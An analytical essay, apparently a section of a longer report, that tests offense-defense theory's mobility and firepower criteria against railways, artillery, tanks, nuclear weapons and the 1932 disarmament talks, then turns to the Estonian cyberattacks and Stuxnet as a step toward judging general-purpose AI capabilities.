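# Do the mobility and firepower criteria of offense-defense theory apply to general-purpose AI capabilities?

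## What the mobility and firepower criteria say

The core claim of offense-defense theory, a body of work in international relations, is that leaders are more tempted to start wars when they believe new technology favors attackers over defenders. Scholars use two rules of thumb to judge which side a technology favors. The mobility criterion is that innovations that let forces move faster favor the attacker, and the firepower criterion is that innovations that add destructive power favor the defender.

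Scholars developed both rules with armies in mind, and applied them to railways, artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons before anyone applied them to computer attacks. General-purpose AI models are a harder case because, like electricity, they improve many other technologies and have no single use. The same model can search a program for flaws, fix them or help someone break in. Once its developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The rules are about moving troops and shooting at them, so whether they can classify AI capabilities as offensive or defensive depends first on what they assume.

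Offense-defense theory dates from the 1970s and 1980s, but the idea behind it is older. Clausewitz observed that if attack were the stronger form of war, nobody would want to do anything but attack. According to the political scientist Keir Lieber's chapter in Goldman and Arquilla's *Cyber Analogies* (2014), the theory's founders believed that nuclear weapons gave defenders a large advantage and should have let the United States and the Soviet Union feel secure. The two governments kept racing to build them anyway, and the founders set out to explain how military technology in general might cause war or peace.

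### The security dilemma

The founding text is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by Robert Jervis. A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis notes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals. States alarm each other because much of what they buy for protection could also be used for attack, and no higher authority enforces promises between them. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any rival's coast and cut off its trade and colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw an offensive weapon aimed at them and tended to overlook that the Germans had reason to see the British fleet the same way. Such a buildup can continue even if neither government wants war,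 because each addition to one fleet gives the other side a reason to enlarge its own.

Jervis argues that how severe the security dilemma is depends on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending with the technology of a given time. In his usage, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divides the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack, which bears mostly on arms races. The second is whether a state with a given stock of forces does better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow, which bears mostly on whether a crisis turns into a war.

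The other variable is distinguishability, or whether others can tell a capability meant for defense from one meant for attack. Where they can, states content with the status quo recognize one another, get warning when a neighbor starts to buy weapons for attack, and have an obvious class of weapons to ban by treaty. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars disagreed about whether anyone could draw the line. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still recognize the clear cases on either side, even without a fine line between them.

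Jervis comes down nearer to Simon. His clearest mark of a purely defensive system is immobility, since a fort cannot occupy the country next door. Limited mobility he found ambiguous. Anti-aircraft weapons seem defensive because they wait for the enemy's planes to arrive, and yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield. He classed weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive. Combining the two variables gives four situations:

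| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell the postures apart** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A security dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Others can tell the postures apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations for it give warning | Doubly stable |

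Most periods of history, in Jervis's judgment, came closest to combining an advantage for defense with postures that others could not tell apart.

If the theory is right, the offense-defense balance matters a great deal. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely, from opportunism to secrecy and failed negotiations. He also notes a good objection from James Fearon, that easy conquest ought to make leaders more careful because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera grants that the deduction seems sound, but he finds very few policymakers in history who reasoned that way.

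### The balance as a ratio of costs

The relative ease of attack and defense is too vague to compare across cases, so most writers measure it in money. Lieber defines the relative cost of attack and defense as the resources an attacker must invest in offensive capability to offset the resources a defender invests in defensive forces. Suppose a country has spent $100 million defending a border, and its neighbor would need $300 million of attacking forces to overcome that defense. The balance is then 3 to 1. If a new technology cuts the neighbor's cost to $150 million, the balance falls to 1.5 to 1. This shift favors the attacker, even though attacking still costs more than defending. Most real shifts are of this kind. Van Evera points out that conquest is almost never easier than defense, and he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual.

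The ratio determines whether an arms race dies out or escalates. At 3 to 1, if the neighbor adds $30 million of attacking forces, the country restores its position with $10 million. If that alarms the neighbor, it can offset the $10 million with $3.3 million, the country then needs $1.1 million, and the responses keep shrinking. Together they total $15 million. At 1 to 2, each attacking dollar cancels two defensive ones, so the same $30 million requires a response of $60 million, followed by $120 million and then $240 million. Jervis argues, without the numbers, that when defense has the advantage, each reaction is smaller than the action that provoked it, and the two sides reach an equilibrium. The arithmetic assumes that each side treats the other's purchases as forces that could attack. If the two sides could tell offensive and defensive postures apart, the neighbor would not respond to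 the country's $10 million of fortifications.

The same ratio also determines how much a state gains by striking first. Van Evera imagines a state that goes from having half as many forces as its opponent to having twice as many. If conquest requires a 3-to-1 advantage, this reversal changes little, because neither state can conquer the other before or after it. If 1.5 to 1 is enough, the state goes from being open to conquest to being able to conquer its opponent, so a surprise attack that might bring about the reversal becomes very tempting.

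The ratio must also be measured at a particular level, because an army can win an engagement and lose the war. Lieber distinguishes the tactical level (single engagements), the operational level (campaigns) and the strategic level (the war as a whole). He recommends judging the balance by campaigns, even though the theory is about decisions to go to war, and no leader would want a war that promised victory in the opening campaigns and defeat in the end, which would seem to favor the strategic level. His reasons are that campaigns very often decide wars and that leaders cannot see far past the first ones, so the prospect of winning those quickly can stand in for the prospect of winning the war. On this reading, a device that helps a platoon take a trench favors the attacker only if the army behind the platoon can then break through.

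The comparison also has to exclude differences in size and skill. A country that outspends its neighbor ten to one will overrun it even if attack costs three times as much as defense, so the speed of the victory reflects its wealth rather than the technology. Incompetence misleads in the same way, so Lieber assumes that states make reasonably intelligent decisions about how to use their forces, given what people know at the time. Differences in size and skill are hard to exclude in practice because most of the evidence comes from wars between unequal opponents, at least one of whom made mistakes.

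### Why speed should help attackers and fire should help defenders

Lieber writes that scholars have struggled to find objective and consistent criteria, but that at least two hypotheses emerge. Innovations that improve mobility "are presumed to favor attackers" because they contribute to "quicker and more decisive warfare," while innovations that improve firepower "seem to favor defenders" because they result in "longer, more indecisive warfare."

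The argument for the mobility criterion starts from the attacker's choice of time and place. Lieber reasons that mobility multiplies this advantage because a fast force can outflank or overwhelm a defender who has not yet reacted, and it spends less time assaulting prepared positions. Cover is the basis of the argument for the firepower criterion. Jervis quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who observed that a defender usually fires from behind some kind of shelter while the opponent crosses open ground. Anything that makes the crossing longer, slower or deadlier helps the defender.

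Both criteria concern the same quantity, the attacker's losses during the advance. If soldiers cross 300 meters of open ground at 100 meters a minute, under fire that hits ten of them each minute, they take three minutes and lose thirty. If their speed doubles, they lose fifteen. If the defender's rate of fire doubles instead, they lose sixty. If both double, they lose thirty again, and the balance between offense and defense is unchanged. The model is crude, but it shows why neither criterion can determine which side benefits when a technology increases both speed and destructive power.

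It also shows what each rule assumes. Because both sides have guns, more firepower raises the attacker's losses only if the defender has better shelter. Artillery that silences half of the defender's positions brings those losses back down. Jervis associates heavy weapons with the attacker. He describes land warfare as largely a contest between fortifications supported by light weapons and mobility supported by heavier weapons that clear the way, and he reports that most nations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack. So the firepower criterion, as later writers state it, holds for fire against people in the open but may fail for fire that destroys fortifications.

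The mobility criterion also has a gap. Mobility can make a war quick without making the attacker win, because defenders can move too. Brodie thought that a properly concentrated French armored reserve could have cut off the German thrust of 1940 and turned it into a disaster for Germany. Mobile forces would then have produced a fast, decisive result in the defender's favor. Speed helps the attacker only to the extent that the attacker gets to use it first. In most land campaigns it is fair to assume the attacker will, which is probably why the criterion has lasted.

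### The dispute over measurement

In a 1984 article, Jack Levy criticized the concept behind both criteria, the offensive/defensive balance of military technology. He found that writers had variously defined it as the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, or the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one of these meanings can be implausible, or true by definition, under another. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical work.

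The objection matters because the definitions can give opposite answers about a single weapon. If two states keep their nuclear missiles unprotected on the ground, neither can seize the other's territory without inviting its own destruction, so defense is very strong by the standard of conquest. But each state must fire its missiles before the other destroys them, which makes offense strong by the standard of striking first. An analyst who switches definitions partway through an argument can reach whichever conclusion is convenient.

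Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied in 1998, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* They defined the balance as the ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the defender's forces. They defined it for a particular pair of states, whereas many earlier writers had described whole eras, and they assumed that both states choose the best strategies and forces available to them. They argued that measuring the balance then takes the same kind of campaign analysis that military planners already do.

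Lieber was not persuaded, and sixteen years later he still called the balance almost impossible to define or measure in any meaningful way. Past estimates give his view some support. European general staffs misjudged the balance before both world wars, and Jervis concluded that there is no simple way to tell whether offense or defense is dominant. He describes how, after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analyses suggested that anti-tank missiles costing $20,000 each had restored the defense's advantage against tanks costing half a million dollars. Although the prices were easy to find, the missiles' effect on a whole campaign was hard to establish. Further study cast doubt on the early conclusion, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgment.

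Glaser and Kaufmann can rightly answer that a bad estimate does not prove that there was nothing to estimate. But their account offers no quick rule, because it treats technology as only one contributor to the balance, along with geography, the size of forces, nationalism, and the ease with which a conqueror can use captured resources for further conquest. No property of a weapon, including speed, can determine the ratio for every pair of states that might use it. A criterion can reasonably indicate only which way the ratio moves when the technology is added and the two opponents are held constant. That claim is smaller than the one Levy attacked and far easier to check, because checking it does not require knowing the ratio itself.

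### A test for the cases

Reduced to a claim about direction, the two criteria become a test with three questions:

1. Does the technology shorten the attacker's time to a decisive result?
2. Does it raise the cost of advancing against a defender?
3. What is the net effect once both sides have it?

A yes to the question about time meets the mobility criterion and suggests an advantage for the attacker, while a yes to the question about cost meets the firepower criterion and suggests an advantage for the defender. A technology can meet both criteria, as in the example of the soldiers crossing open ground, and then the advantage depends only on which effect is larger.

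The condition that both sides have the technology follows from the rule about setting aside size and skill. An army with tanks will beat an army without them, whether tanks favor offense or defense, because it is stronger. A period when only one side has a capability may still be dangerous, and it can last long enough to decide a war, but it is a disparity in power and should be analyzed separately. The test also excludes distinguishability, which concerns what others can infer from a capability. A capability can help defenders a great deal and still look exactly like preparation for an attack.

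Applying the test to software requires a few terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner does not want. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and the patch gap is the time between its release and its installation on the machines that need it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. An n-day is a vulnerability that has been disclosed but is still unpatched on some machines.

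The cost ratio has a rough counterpart in software. Defenders spend money on finding vulnerabilities and on writing and installing patches, while attackers spend it on finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. Attackers lose part of that investment whenever a patch reaches the machines they were targeting. The ratio can differ sharply between zero-days and n-days. An attacker who wants a zero-day has to pay for the search, but can then use the vulnerability against every machine that runs the flawed software. With an n-day, someone else has already found the vulnerability, but the attacker has fewer targets as more owners install the patch.

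## Railways, artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons

Scholars drew the mobility and firepower criteria from land warfare, so that is where the criteria should be easiest to apply. If they cannot classify a railway or a tank as offensive or defensive, there is little reason to expect them to classify software. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested them on four technologies that changed warfare after 1850, and he later extended the work in his book *War and the Engineers*. Railways and tanks made armies more mobile. The rifles and artillery of the late nineteenth century increased their firepower, and nuclear weapons increased it far more.

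Lieber asked whether each technology helped attackers or defenders in battle, and whether leaders went to war because of what they believed about it. These are separate questions, because a criterion could classify a weapon correctly even if no leader acted on the classification.

### Railways

By the 1860s, trains could move troops at up to ten times marching speed. On the mobility criterion, this should have favored attackers, and Prussia's wars look like good evidence that it did. Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and united Germany in the process. In his chapter in Goldman and Arquilla, Lieber sets out the argument made by the theory's supporters. The Danish war proves little because Prussia was so much stronger, but Austria and France both appeared to have greater military strength and more fighting experience than Prussia, and both lost quickly.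 Supporters conclude that railways gave the invader its advantage and that Prussian leaders recognized and took the opportunity.

Austria and France also had extensive railways, so railways alone cannot explain Prussia's victories over them. Prussia's general staff had worked out its timetables in advance, while many French reservists in 1870 had to cross the country to a depot before they could set out for the front. A test of the technology has to exclude such differences in skill. It is also not entirely clear who the attacker was in 1870, because France declared war and briefly occupied the German town of Saarbrücken before the German armies invaded France.

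A more basic problem is that a railway is useful only to an army that controls the track. Van Evera points out that invaders could not use the defenders' lines, because track gauges differed between countries and retreating defenders tore up the rails. Attackers could ride to the frontier but had to walk from there, while defenders could keep bringing up troops by train.

Suppose that troops travel 20 kilometers a day on foot and 200 by train. An attacker must cross 200 kilometers of its own country and then 100 kilometers of the defender's, while the defender must bring its reserves 300 kilometers to the same spot. On foot, both take 15 days. With railways, the attacker takes six days, one to reach the frontier by train and five to march the rest of the way, while the defender takes a day and a half. Railways meet the mobility criterion because they cut the attacker's time by more than half,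 but they leave the attacker worse off because the defender now arrives four and a half days before it.

The example assumes that the defender is ready to move. If the defender needs two weeks to call up its reserves, the attacker easily wins the race. Something like this happened to France in 1870. So railways favored whichever side mobilized first. That is often the aggressor, since it knows when the war will start, but a well-prepared defender would gain the same advantage.

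An invader could also rebuild the track. In 1864 William Sherman's Union army advanced on Atlanta while relying for supplies on a single line that ran hundreds of miles through hostile country. Construction crews repaired the line when Confederate troops damaged it, and Sherman had to leave many soldiers behind to guard it. Prussia adopted only part of the American method. In 1870 the French fortress of Toul blocked the main line toward Paris until late September, weeks after the Germans had won the decisive battles near the frontier.

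Van Evera, one of the theory's leading supporters, lists the railroad, along with the machine gun, among the technologies that strengthened the defense. The mobility criterion would instead classify railways as favoring the offense. Van Evera seems right that railways made both sides more mobile but helped the defender more once the fighting moved onto its territory.

### Rifles, machine guns and artillery

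The firepower criterion fits the historical record better. Between the 1860s and 1914, armies acquired accurate, fast-firing rifles, machine guns and much more powerful artillery. By this criterion, these weapons should have favored defenders, and they did on the Western Front of the First World War, where attacks that caused hundreds of thousands of casualties moved the line by a few miles.

Van Evera attributes the stalemate to rifles and machine guns combined with barbed wire, trenches and railways. The guns, wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage at the point of attack, and the railways let them reinforce that point faster than the attacker could. He adds that a larger army can help either side. It helps the attacker by letting him sweep past border forts without leaving most of his men behind to besiege them. But once armies are large enough to cover the whole frontier, as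 they were in France, size helps the defender because the attacker has no flank to go around. On the Eastern Front, soldiers with similar weapons held a much longer line more thinly, and armies advanced and retreated over hundreds of miles.

Heavier fire could also increase an attacker's casualties without making a war less decisive. At Gravelotte in August 1870, French defenders with better rifles inflicted about 20,000 casualties on the Germans and suffered about 12,000. But the French army then withdrew into the fortress of Metz, where the Germans surrounded it and forced it to surrender in October.

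Artillery helped attackers. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, summarizes Lieber's argument that attackers need firepower to break through before reinforcements arrive, to suppress defenders' fire, and to hinder defenders from retreating to fight again. By 1917 gunners could land shells just ahead of their own advancing infantry, keeping defenders in their dugouts until the attackers had almost reached them. Infantry also learned to spread out and move in short rushes from cover to cover. In *Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of *War and the Engineers*, the political scientist Damon Coletta gives such "duck-and-cover tactics" as Lieber's example of how armies could overcome firepower.

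With these methods attackers often took the front trenches, but they could rarely keep going. The infantry had to cross broken ground on foot and soon outran its own artillery, while the defender's reserves arrived by train. In March 1918 a German offensive advanced about 40 miles, farther than any attack in the west since 1914, but still did not win the war. By the end of the war, the defender's advantage came at least as much from faster reinforcement as from heavier fire, so the case that best fits the firepower criterion depends partly on mobility.

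The outbreak of the war is harder for the theory to explain. If the new weapons favored defense, leaders should have been reluctant to attack. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argued that they had misread the technology. Armies glorified attack and adopted offensive plans, while civilian elites and much of the public expected the attacker to have the advantage. Jervis wrote that if leaders had understood the weapons, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of invading enemy territory.

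Mistaken beliefs about the offense-defense balance may lead to war, but including them makes the theory hard to test. Its proponents can attribute a war to the real balance if attack was easy and to a mistaken belief if attack was hard. Testing the theory therefore requires evidence of what leaders believed other than the fact that they went to war.

Van Evera offers some evidence that leaders expected a short war. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army on the ground that "the affair will already have been settled" by the time reservists were ready, three or four weeks into a war. But Joffre wanted more troops, so he had reason to say this whether or not he expected a short war. Lieber reached a different conclusion using newer histories based on recently opened archives. As Blagden reports it, at least some strategists in 1914 knew that defenders had a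 tactical advantage but thought clever maneuver could overcome it. They also recognized that the war would be costly and might well be long. German leaders attacked anyway, because they expected victory to improve Germany's position among the great powers. If Lieber is right, leaders understood the weapons fairly well, and this did not stop them from attacking.

### Tanks

If mobility favors the attacker, the tank should have restored the attacker's advantage. The standard evidence for this is the German campaigns against Poland in 1939 and France in 1940. German commanders concentrated tanks, motorized infantry and aircraft against a narrow stretch of the front, broke through, and drove deep behind it before the defenders could respond. Writers call this method blitzkrieg, or lightning war. France had held out for four years in the First World War, but in 1940 it asked for an armistice after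 six weeks.

The best argument for calling tanks offensive comes from Sean Lynn-Jones, a longtime editor of the journal *International Security*. In a 1995 passage that Lieber quotes in Goldman and Arquilla, Lynn-Jones grants that tanks are useful for both attack and defense. But he argues that blitzkrieg offensives would be virtually impossible without tanks, so tanks make offensive strategies far cheaper. He is right to compare how much each side would lose if nobody had the weapon, and pointing out that defenders use tanks too is not enough to rebut him.

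In Lieber's account, defenders need mobility to reinforce threatened points, give up ground to gain time, and counterattack. At Kursk in July 1943, Soviet commanders expected a German armored offensive. They prepared several belts of defenses with large tank forces behind them, and stopped the attack in under two weeks. German armored divisions spent much of the rest of the war trying to close gaps in their own line. Although individual campaigns were often much faster in the Second World War than in the First, the war in Europe lasted more than a year longer.

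The comparison between the two sides in 1940 also fits the criterion poorly. France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but the Germans had grouped theirs in armored divisions with radios and close air support, while the French had spread many of theirs among the infantry. Blagden notes that the German victory also owed much to lucky surprise and poor Allied operations. If the French had deployed the same machines differently, the campaign might have been slower.

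Van Evera accepts much of this. He attributes the attacker's advantage in this period to motorized armor together with an offensive doctrine for using it, and writes that blitzkrieg doctrine "fashioned armor technology into an offensive instrument." According to Coletta, Lieber separates equipment from doctrine because equipment is easier to measure and because powerful armies generally work out the best use of what they have. Coletta objects that Lieber therefore never engages Van Evera's argument on its own terms. Coletta also cites Adam Stulberg and Michael Salomone's account of the long German reorganization and experimentation between the wars, which suggests that armies do not all find the best use of a weapon at the same time.

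Coletta's argument on this point seems stronger than Lieber's, but it does not support the mobility criterion. If tanks favored the attacker only once an army had learned to concentrate them, an analyst in 1930 could not have predicted their effect on the offense-defense balance from their speed alone. The analyst would also have had to guess which doctrine armies would adopt.

Supporters of the theory also argue that the promise of armored warfare emboldened Hitler. Lieber finds that Hitler's decision for war in 1939 was political, meant to improve Germany's relative power by defeating its rivals. The timing fits Lieber's view, because Hitler went to war before he had the plan that made blitzkrieg famous. He ordered an attack in the west in October 1939 but adopted the plan to send the main armored force through the Ardennes only the following February.

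### The World Disarmament Conference of 1932

Before any of these campaigns, governments had tried to decide whether tanks were offensive. The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about sixty states. Britain's John Simon and others pressed for what delegates called qualitative disarmament, which meant abolishing the kinds of weapons most useful for aggression as well as bargaining over how many weapons each state could keep. In April the delegates accepted the principle and asked expert commissions to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defenses, or most threatening to civilians.

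These descriptions fit different weapons. A bomber threatens civilians but cannot occupy a province, and a heavy gun can wreck a frontier fort without coming near a city. The experts also worked for governments, and their answers tended to depend on which weapons those governments owned. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to have tanks, military aircraft, submarines and most heavy artillery. German delegates argued that the victors had already listed the aggressive weapons in the treaty and should now give them up too. Britain and the United States, which had large surface fleets, wanted to abolish submarines and keep battleships. States with weaker navies replied that submarines protected their coasts and that battleships were the threat.

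Tanks divided the delegates in the same way. Some wanted to abolish all tanks, as US President Herbert Hoover proposed in June 1932. Others wanted to ban only the heaviest but disagreed about what counted as heavy. A British draft treaty of March 1933 set the limit at 16 tons, which would have let the British army keep its medium tanks. Germany left that October, and the conference never produced a treaty.

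The tank's best-known advocates disagreed about whether aggressive weapons could be identified. J. F. C. Fuller and B. H. Liddell Hart, both former British officers, had spent years urging armies to build around the tank. In "What Is an Aggressive Weapon?", published in the *English Review* in June 1932, Fuller rejected the idea that experts could single such weapons out. Liddell Hart took the other side in the July issue. He was willing to abolish tanks and heavy guns because he thought attackers could not overcome modern defenses without them. Sixty years later, Lynn-Jones made essentially the same comparison between attackers' prospects with and without a weapon.

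Marion Boggs collected the record of these efforts in a 1941 study, *Attempts to Define and Limit "Aggressive" Armament in Diplomacy and Strategy*. Their failure is weak support for critics of the theory who cite it to argue that there is no real difference between offensive and defensive weapons, because a government with submarines has reason to call them defensive whether or not they are. The conference does show that a classification, such as the claim that tanks on the whole help attackers, can be roughly right and still useless for a treaty. A treaty needs a limit, such as a weight in tons, that inspectors can check and that states will accept even when it means giving up weapons.

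### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons raised destructive power more than any earlier innovation. On the firepower criterion, they should overwhelmingly favor defense, and the theory's supporters say they do. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without fighting directly. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a 1995 conference paper, James Fearon calls the theory's historical support "decidedly mixed" but counts peace among the major powers in the nuclear era in its favor.

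The argument for calling nuclear weapons defensive is that conquering a neighbor is not worthwhile if the neighbor would destroy the invader's cities in retaliation. The label is still odd, since a nuclear warhead cannot shield a city.

The argument depends on the neighbor having a secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. Suppose the neighbor has 200 warheads and the attacker can destroy 90 percent of them on the ground. The remaining 20 could still ruin the attacker. If better sensors and more accurate missiles raise the figure to 99.5 percent, only one warhead remains, and a reckless leader might risk an attack. The attacker's missiles are also firepower, and here they help the side that strikes first.

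The meaning of "firepower" changes when the term is applied to nuclear weapons. The original argument concerned fire that kills advancing soldiers and so prolongs a war. Nuclear retaliation would kill people far from any front, and a nuclear war might be over in a day. The supporters may be right that nuclear weapons favor defense, but the reasoning behind the firepower criterion does not show it. That conclusion needs a separate theory of deterrence, based on fear of punishment.

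The two criteria also conflict here. According to the editors' introduction to Goldman and Arquilla, intercontinental missiles could reach any point on earth in about half an hour. They move destructive force far faster than any railway or tank, so on the mobility criterion they should favor attackers. Blagden adds that they greatly reduced the protection oceans once gave. Nothing in the criteria indicates whether mobility or firepower should count for more.

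Lieber's main evidence is the arms race that had puzzled the theory's founders, in which both superpowers spent heavily on forces designed to destroy each other's missiles. Supporters reply that leaders failed to appreciate how strong the defense had become, which is also how they explain 1914. Lieber attributes the arms race to ordinary competition for power. Nuclear weapons did not end that competition, he argues, because leaders could still use brinkmanship, deliberately raising the risk of war to make an opponent back down.

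He and Daryl Press, another political scientist, later gave a further reason. They argue that states compete to find and destroy each other's nuclear forces because success would free them from the threat of retaliation, and that advances in surveillance and targeting have brought the United States closer to this than ever. In an early example that Blagden cites, the United States improved its ability to destroy the small Soviet arsenal between 1950 and 1952. By 1953 its policies had become more confrontational, because officials thought they could keep retaliation to a level they might tolerate. If that history is right, the arms race was less irrational than the supporters suggest, because the advantage of defense was real but could erode, and each side had to keep spending to preserve its own or undermine the other's.

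### Lieber's conclusion and its critics

Lieber concluded that technology can occasionally favor offense or defense, but that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war." In his alternative theory, technological opportunism, states that want more power look for ways to use whatever technology is available, including technology that others consider defensive. For example, a line of forts can free troops to attack somewhere else. Lieber finds that leaders in Prussia's wars, in 1914 and in 1939 chose war to improve their state's position, then used the weapons they had as best they could.

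If Lieber is right about the leaders, the theory loses much of its value as an explanation of war. The criteria could still work as rules for classifying technology, because whether tanks made conquest easier is a separate question from whether Hitler would have invaded Poland without them. Lieber's general argument against this use is that attackers and defenders both need mobility and firepower. They do, but they may not benefit equally, and a criterion about the direction of change requires only that one side benefit more. The history of the railways is stronger evidence against the mobility criterion. Once an invader had crossed the border, railways helped the defender more, for reasons unrelated to the speed of the trains.

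Coletta points out that the balance of power, which Lieber wants to use in place of the offense-defense balance, may be just as hard to measure. Power also depends on skill, geography and political unity at home, the kinds of factors Lieber excludes from offense-defense theory when he criticizes it.

The theory's supporters disagree about how to repair it. Van Evera includes military doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments and alliances in the balance, along with technology. He thinks the record of wars since 1789 clearly supports the theory. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) reports the complaint that a balance defined this broadly cannot be measured and makes the theory nearly true by definition, because if the balance includes everything that makes conquest easy, states will naturally conquer more when it favors offense. Lynn-Jones nevertheless finds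 many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive. He recommends that scholars stop looking for a single balance and accept that there are several, some global, some regional and some specific to a pair of states.

Blagden's revision of the theory is narrower. Like Lieber, he treats the causes of rivalry as political, and he argues that the relative ease of attack affects whether and when a rival decides to fight. That ease, he says, always depends on technology and geography together. In his simplest example, the money that buys rifles for two soldiers who will walk across a border may buy one rifle and a boat for a single marine, so crossing water doubles the attacker's cost per soldier even though the rifle is the same.

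To test the idea, Blagden looks at attacks that states postponed. Wars that happened are a biased sample, since in every one of them somebody thought that attacking was worth it. An attack that came late, or never came, can show what held it back:

- In 1940 the German army routed the British in France but could not follow them across the Channel, because Germany could not gain control of the sea and the air there. Blagden acknowledges that leaders in Berlin also disagreed about priorities.
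- The Allies put off their landing in northern France from 1942 to 1944 while they gathered an overwhelming force, and even then bad weather delayed it.
- Germany put off its invasion of the Soviet Union from mid-May to late June 1941, which Blagden attributes largely to spring rains that left the ground too soft for tracked vehicles.

The Soviet case is the most useful because the two sides' resources hardly changed in those five weeks. Germany's tanks were the same in May as in June, but much less useful for attack in May. Historians also blame the delay on the German campaign in the Balkans that spring, which weakens the example. All three attacks were part of a war already under way, so they are better evidence about when states expand a war than about why they start one.

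Blagden's argument shows that Lieber went too far if he meant that the relative ease of attack hardly matters, but it does not restore the mobility and firepower criteria. Blagden considers it meaningless to assess whether a technology is offensive without knowing where it will be used, and the criteria were attractive because they seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary. He also counts human skill as part of technology, since no weapon has any effect without people to use it. This is harder to accept, because two armies with identical tanks but different training would then have different technologies, and no comparison could ever give both sides the same one. Geography is easier to add, because an analyst can state it as a condition. For example, railways favor a defender fighting on its own network, and tanks favor an attacker on dry, open ground if its commanders know how to concentrate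 them.

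## Estonia and Stuxnet: the criteria applied to computer attacks

Geography shaped how much railways and tanks helped an attacker, but computer networks have no obvious geography. Writers on whether computer attacks favor offense often discuss two operations. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic, and in 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Scholars seem to lean toward the view that offense has the advantage but have reached no consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

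### The two operations

The Estonian attacks grew out of a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. According to Malone (2012), *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, the government moved the memorial from its central site to a cemetery despite Russian threats and riots by members of Estonia's Russian minority. From April 26 to May 23, attackers overloaded Estonian servers with traffic. Much of it probably came from botnets, networks of ordinary computers that someone has taken over and controls remotely.

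The security company Arbor Networks counted 128 attacks, most of them shorter than an hour and seven longer than ten hours. The attacks took down the websites of the presidency, the parliament, almost all the ministries, three news organizations and two of the biggest banks. The sites went down and came back for weeks, but Estonia kept the memorial in the cemetery.

Stuxnet was a much larger project. The journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel built it to disrupt uranium enrichment at Natanz, an Iranian plant with no connection to the internet. It spread through vulnerabilities in Microsoft Windows, several of them zero-days, but it only copied itself unless it found a particular kind of Siemens industrial control equipment. The security company Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people wrote it in six months, not counting managers and testers. Sanger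 reported that the whole effort took several years and included trials on working centrifuges.

Lieber would apply offense-defense theory only to military operations that use computers to damage an enemy's military capability for political ends. The attacks on Estonia hardly qualify, since their targets were mostly civilian. Stuxnet qualifies if uranium enrichment counts as a military capability.

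### Mobility without distance

In his chapter in Goldman and Arquilla, Lieber writes that mobility in cyberspace "appears to favor offense in spades," because a computer attack arrives almost instantly, and defenders may get no warning and may not notice the attack even while it does damage. Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* (2024), describe a similar view in a 2012 paper by Aucsmith, who thought the compression of time and space gives attackers "omnipotent mobility" to choose when and where to strike.

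Stuxnet fits this description poorly. Its code could cross the world in under a second, but the people who wrote it needed years to learn how the plant worked and build code that would break it. Symantec's analysts dated three versions to June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. An invader in 1870 had a similar problem with trains, which were fast up to the frontier but of little use beyond it. If the mobility criterion concerns how long an attacker takes to achieve a decisive result, the speed of transmission made almost no difference to Stuxnet.

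The Estonian attacks took much less preparation than Stuxnet, but they were not decisive. Malone writes that the attackers in both cases succeeded on every level, which is true only if success means getting past the defenses.

Instant communication also helps defenders, who can send a warning or a fix over the same networks. And if all computer attacks travel at about the same speed, mobility cannot distinguish those that favor offense from those that don't. Scholars devised the criterion to compare a new technology with what armies had before, as when trains replaced marching. It may explain why computer attacks in general differ from land warfare, but it does little to explain how a flood of traffic differs from a program that wrecks centrifuges.

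### Firepower without ground to cross

Lieber's analysis of cyberspace has a heading for mobility but not for firepower. Instead, he considers cost, complexity and a group of "other attributes."

On complexity, he argues that defenders must protect an entire network, while an attacker needs to find only one weak point. According to figures he cites from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, security software grew from several thousand lines of code to nearly 10 million in 20 years, while malicious programs stayed at about 125 lines. Stuxnet was an exception, with code that Symantec called "incredibly large." The other attributes are that victims have trouble tracing an attack to its source, that knowledge of defensive methods also helps attackers, and that an attack on command systems might paralyze an army, whereas nobody expects computer defense alone to win a war.

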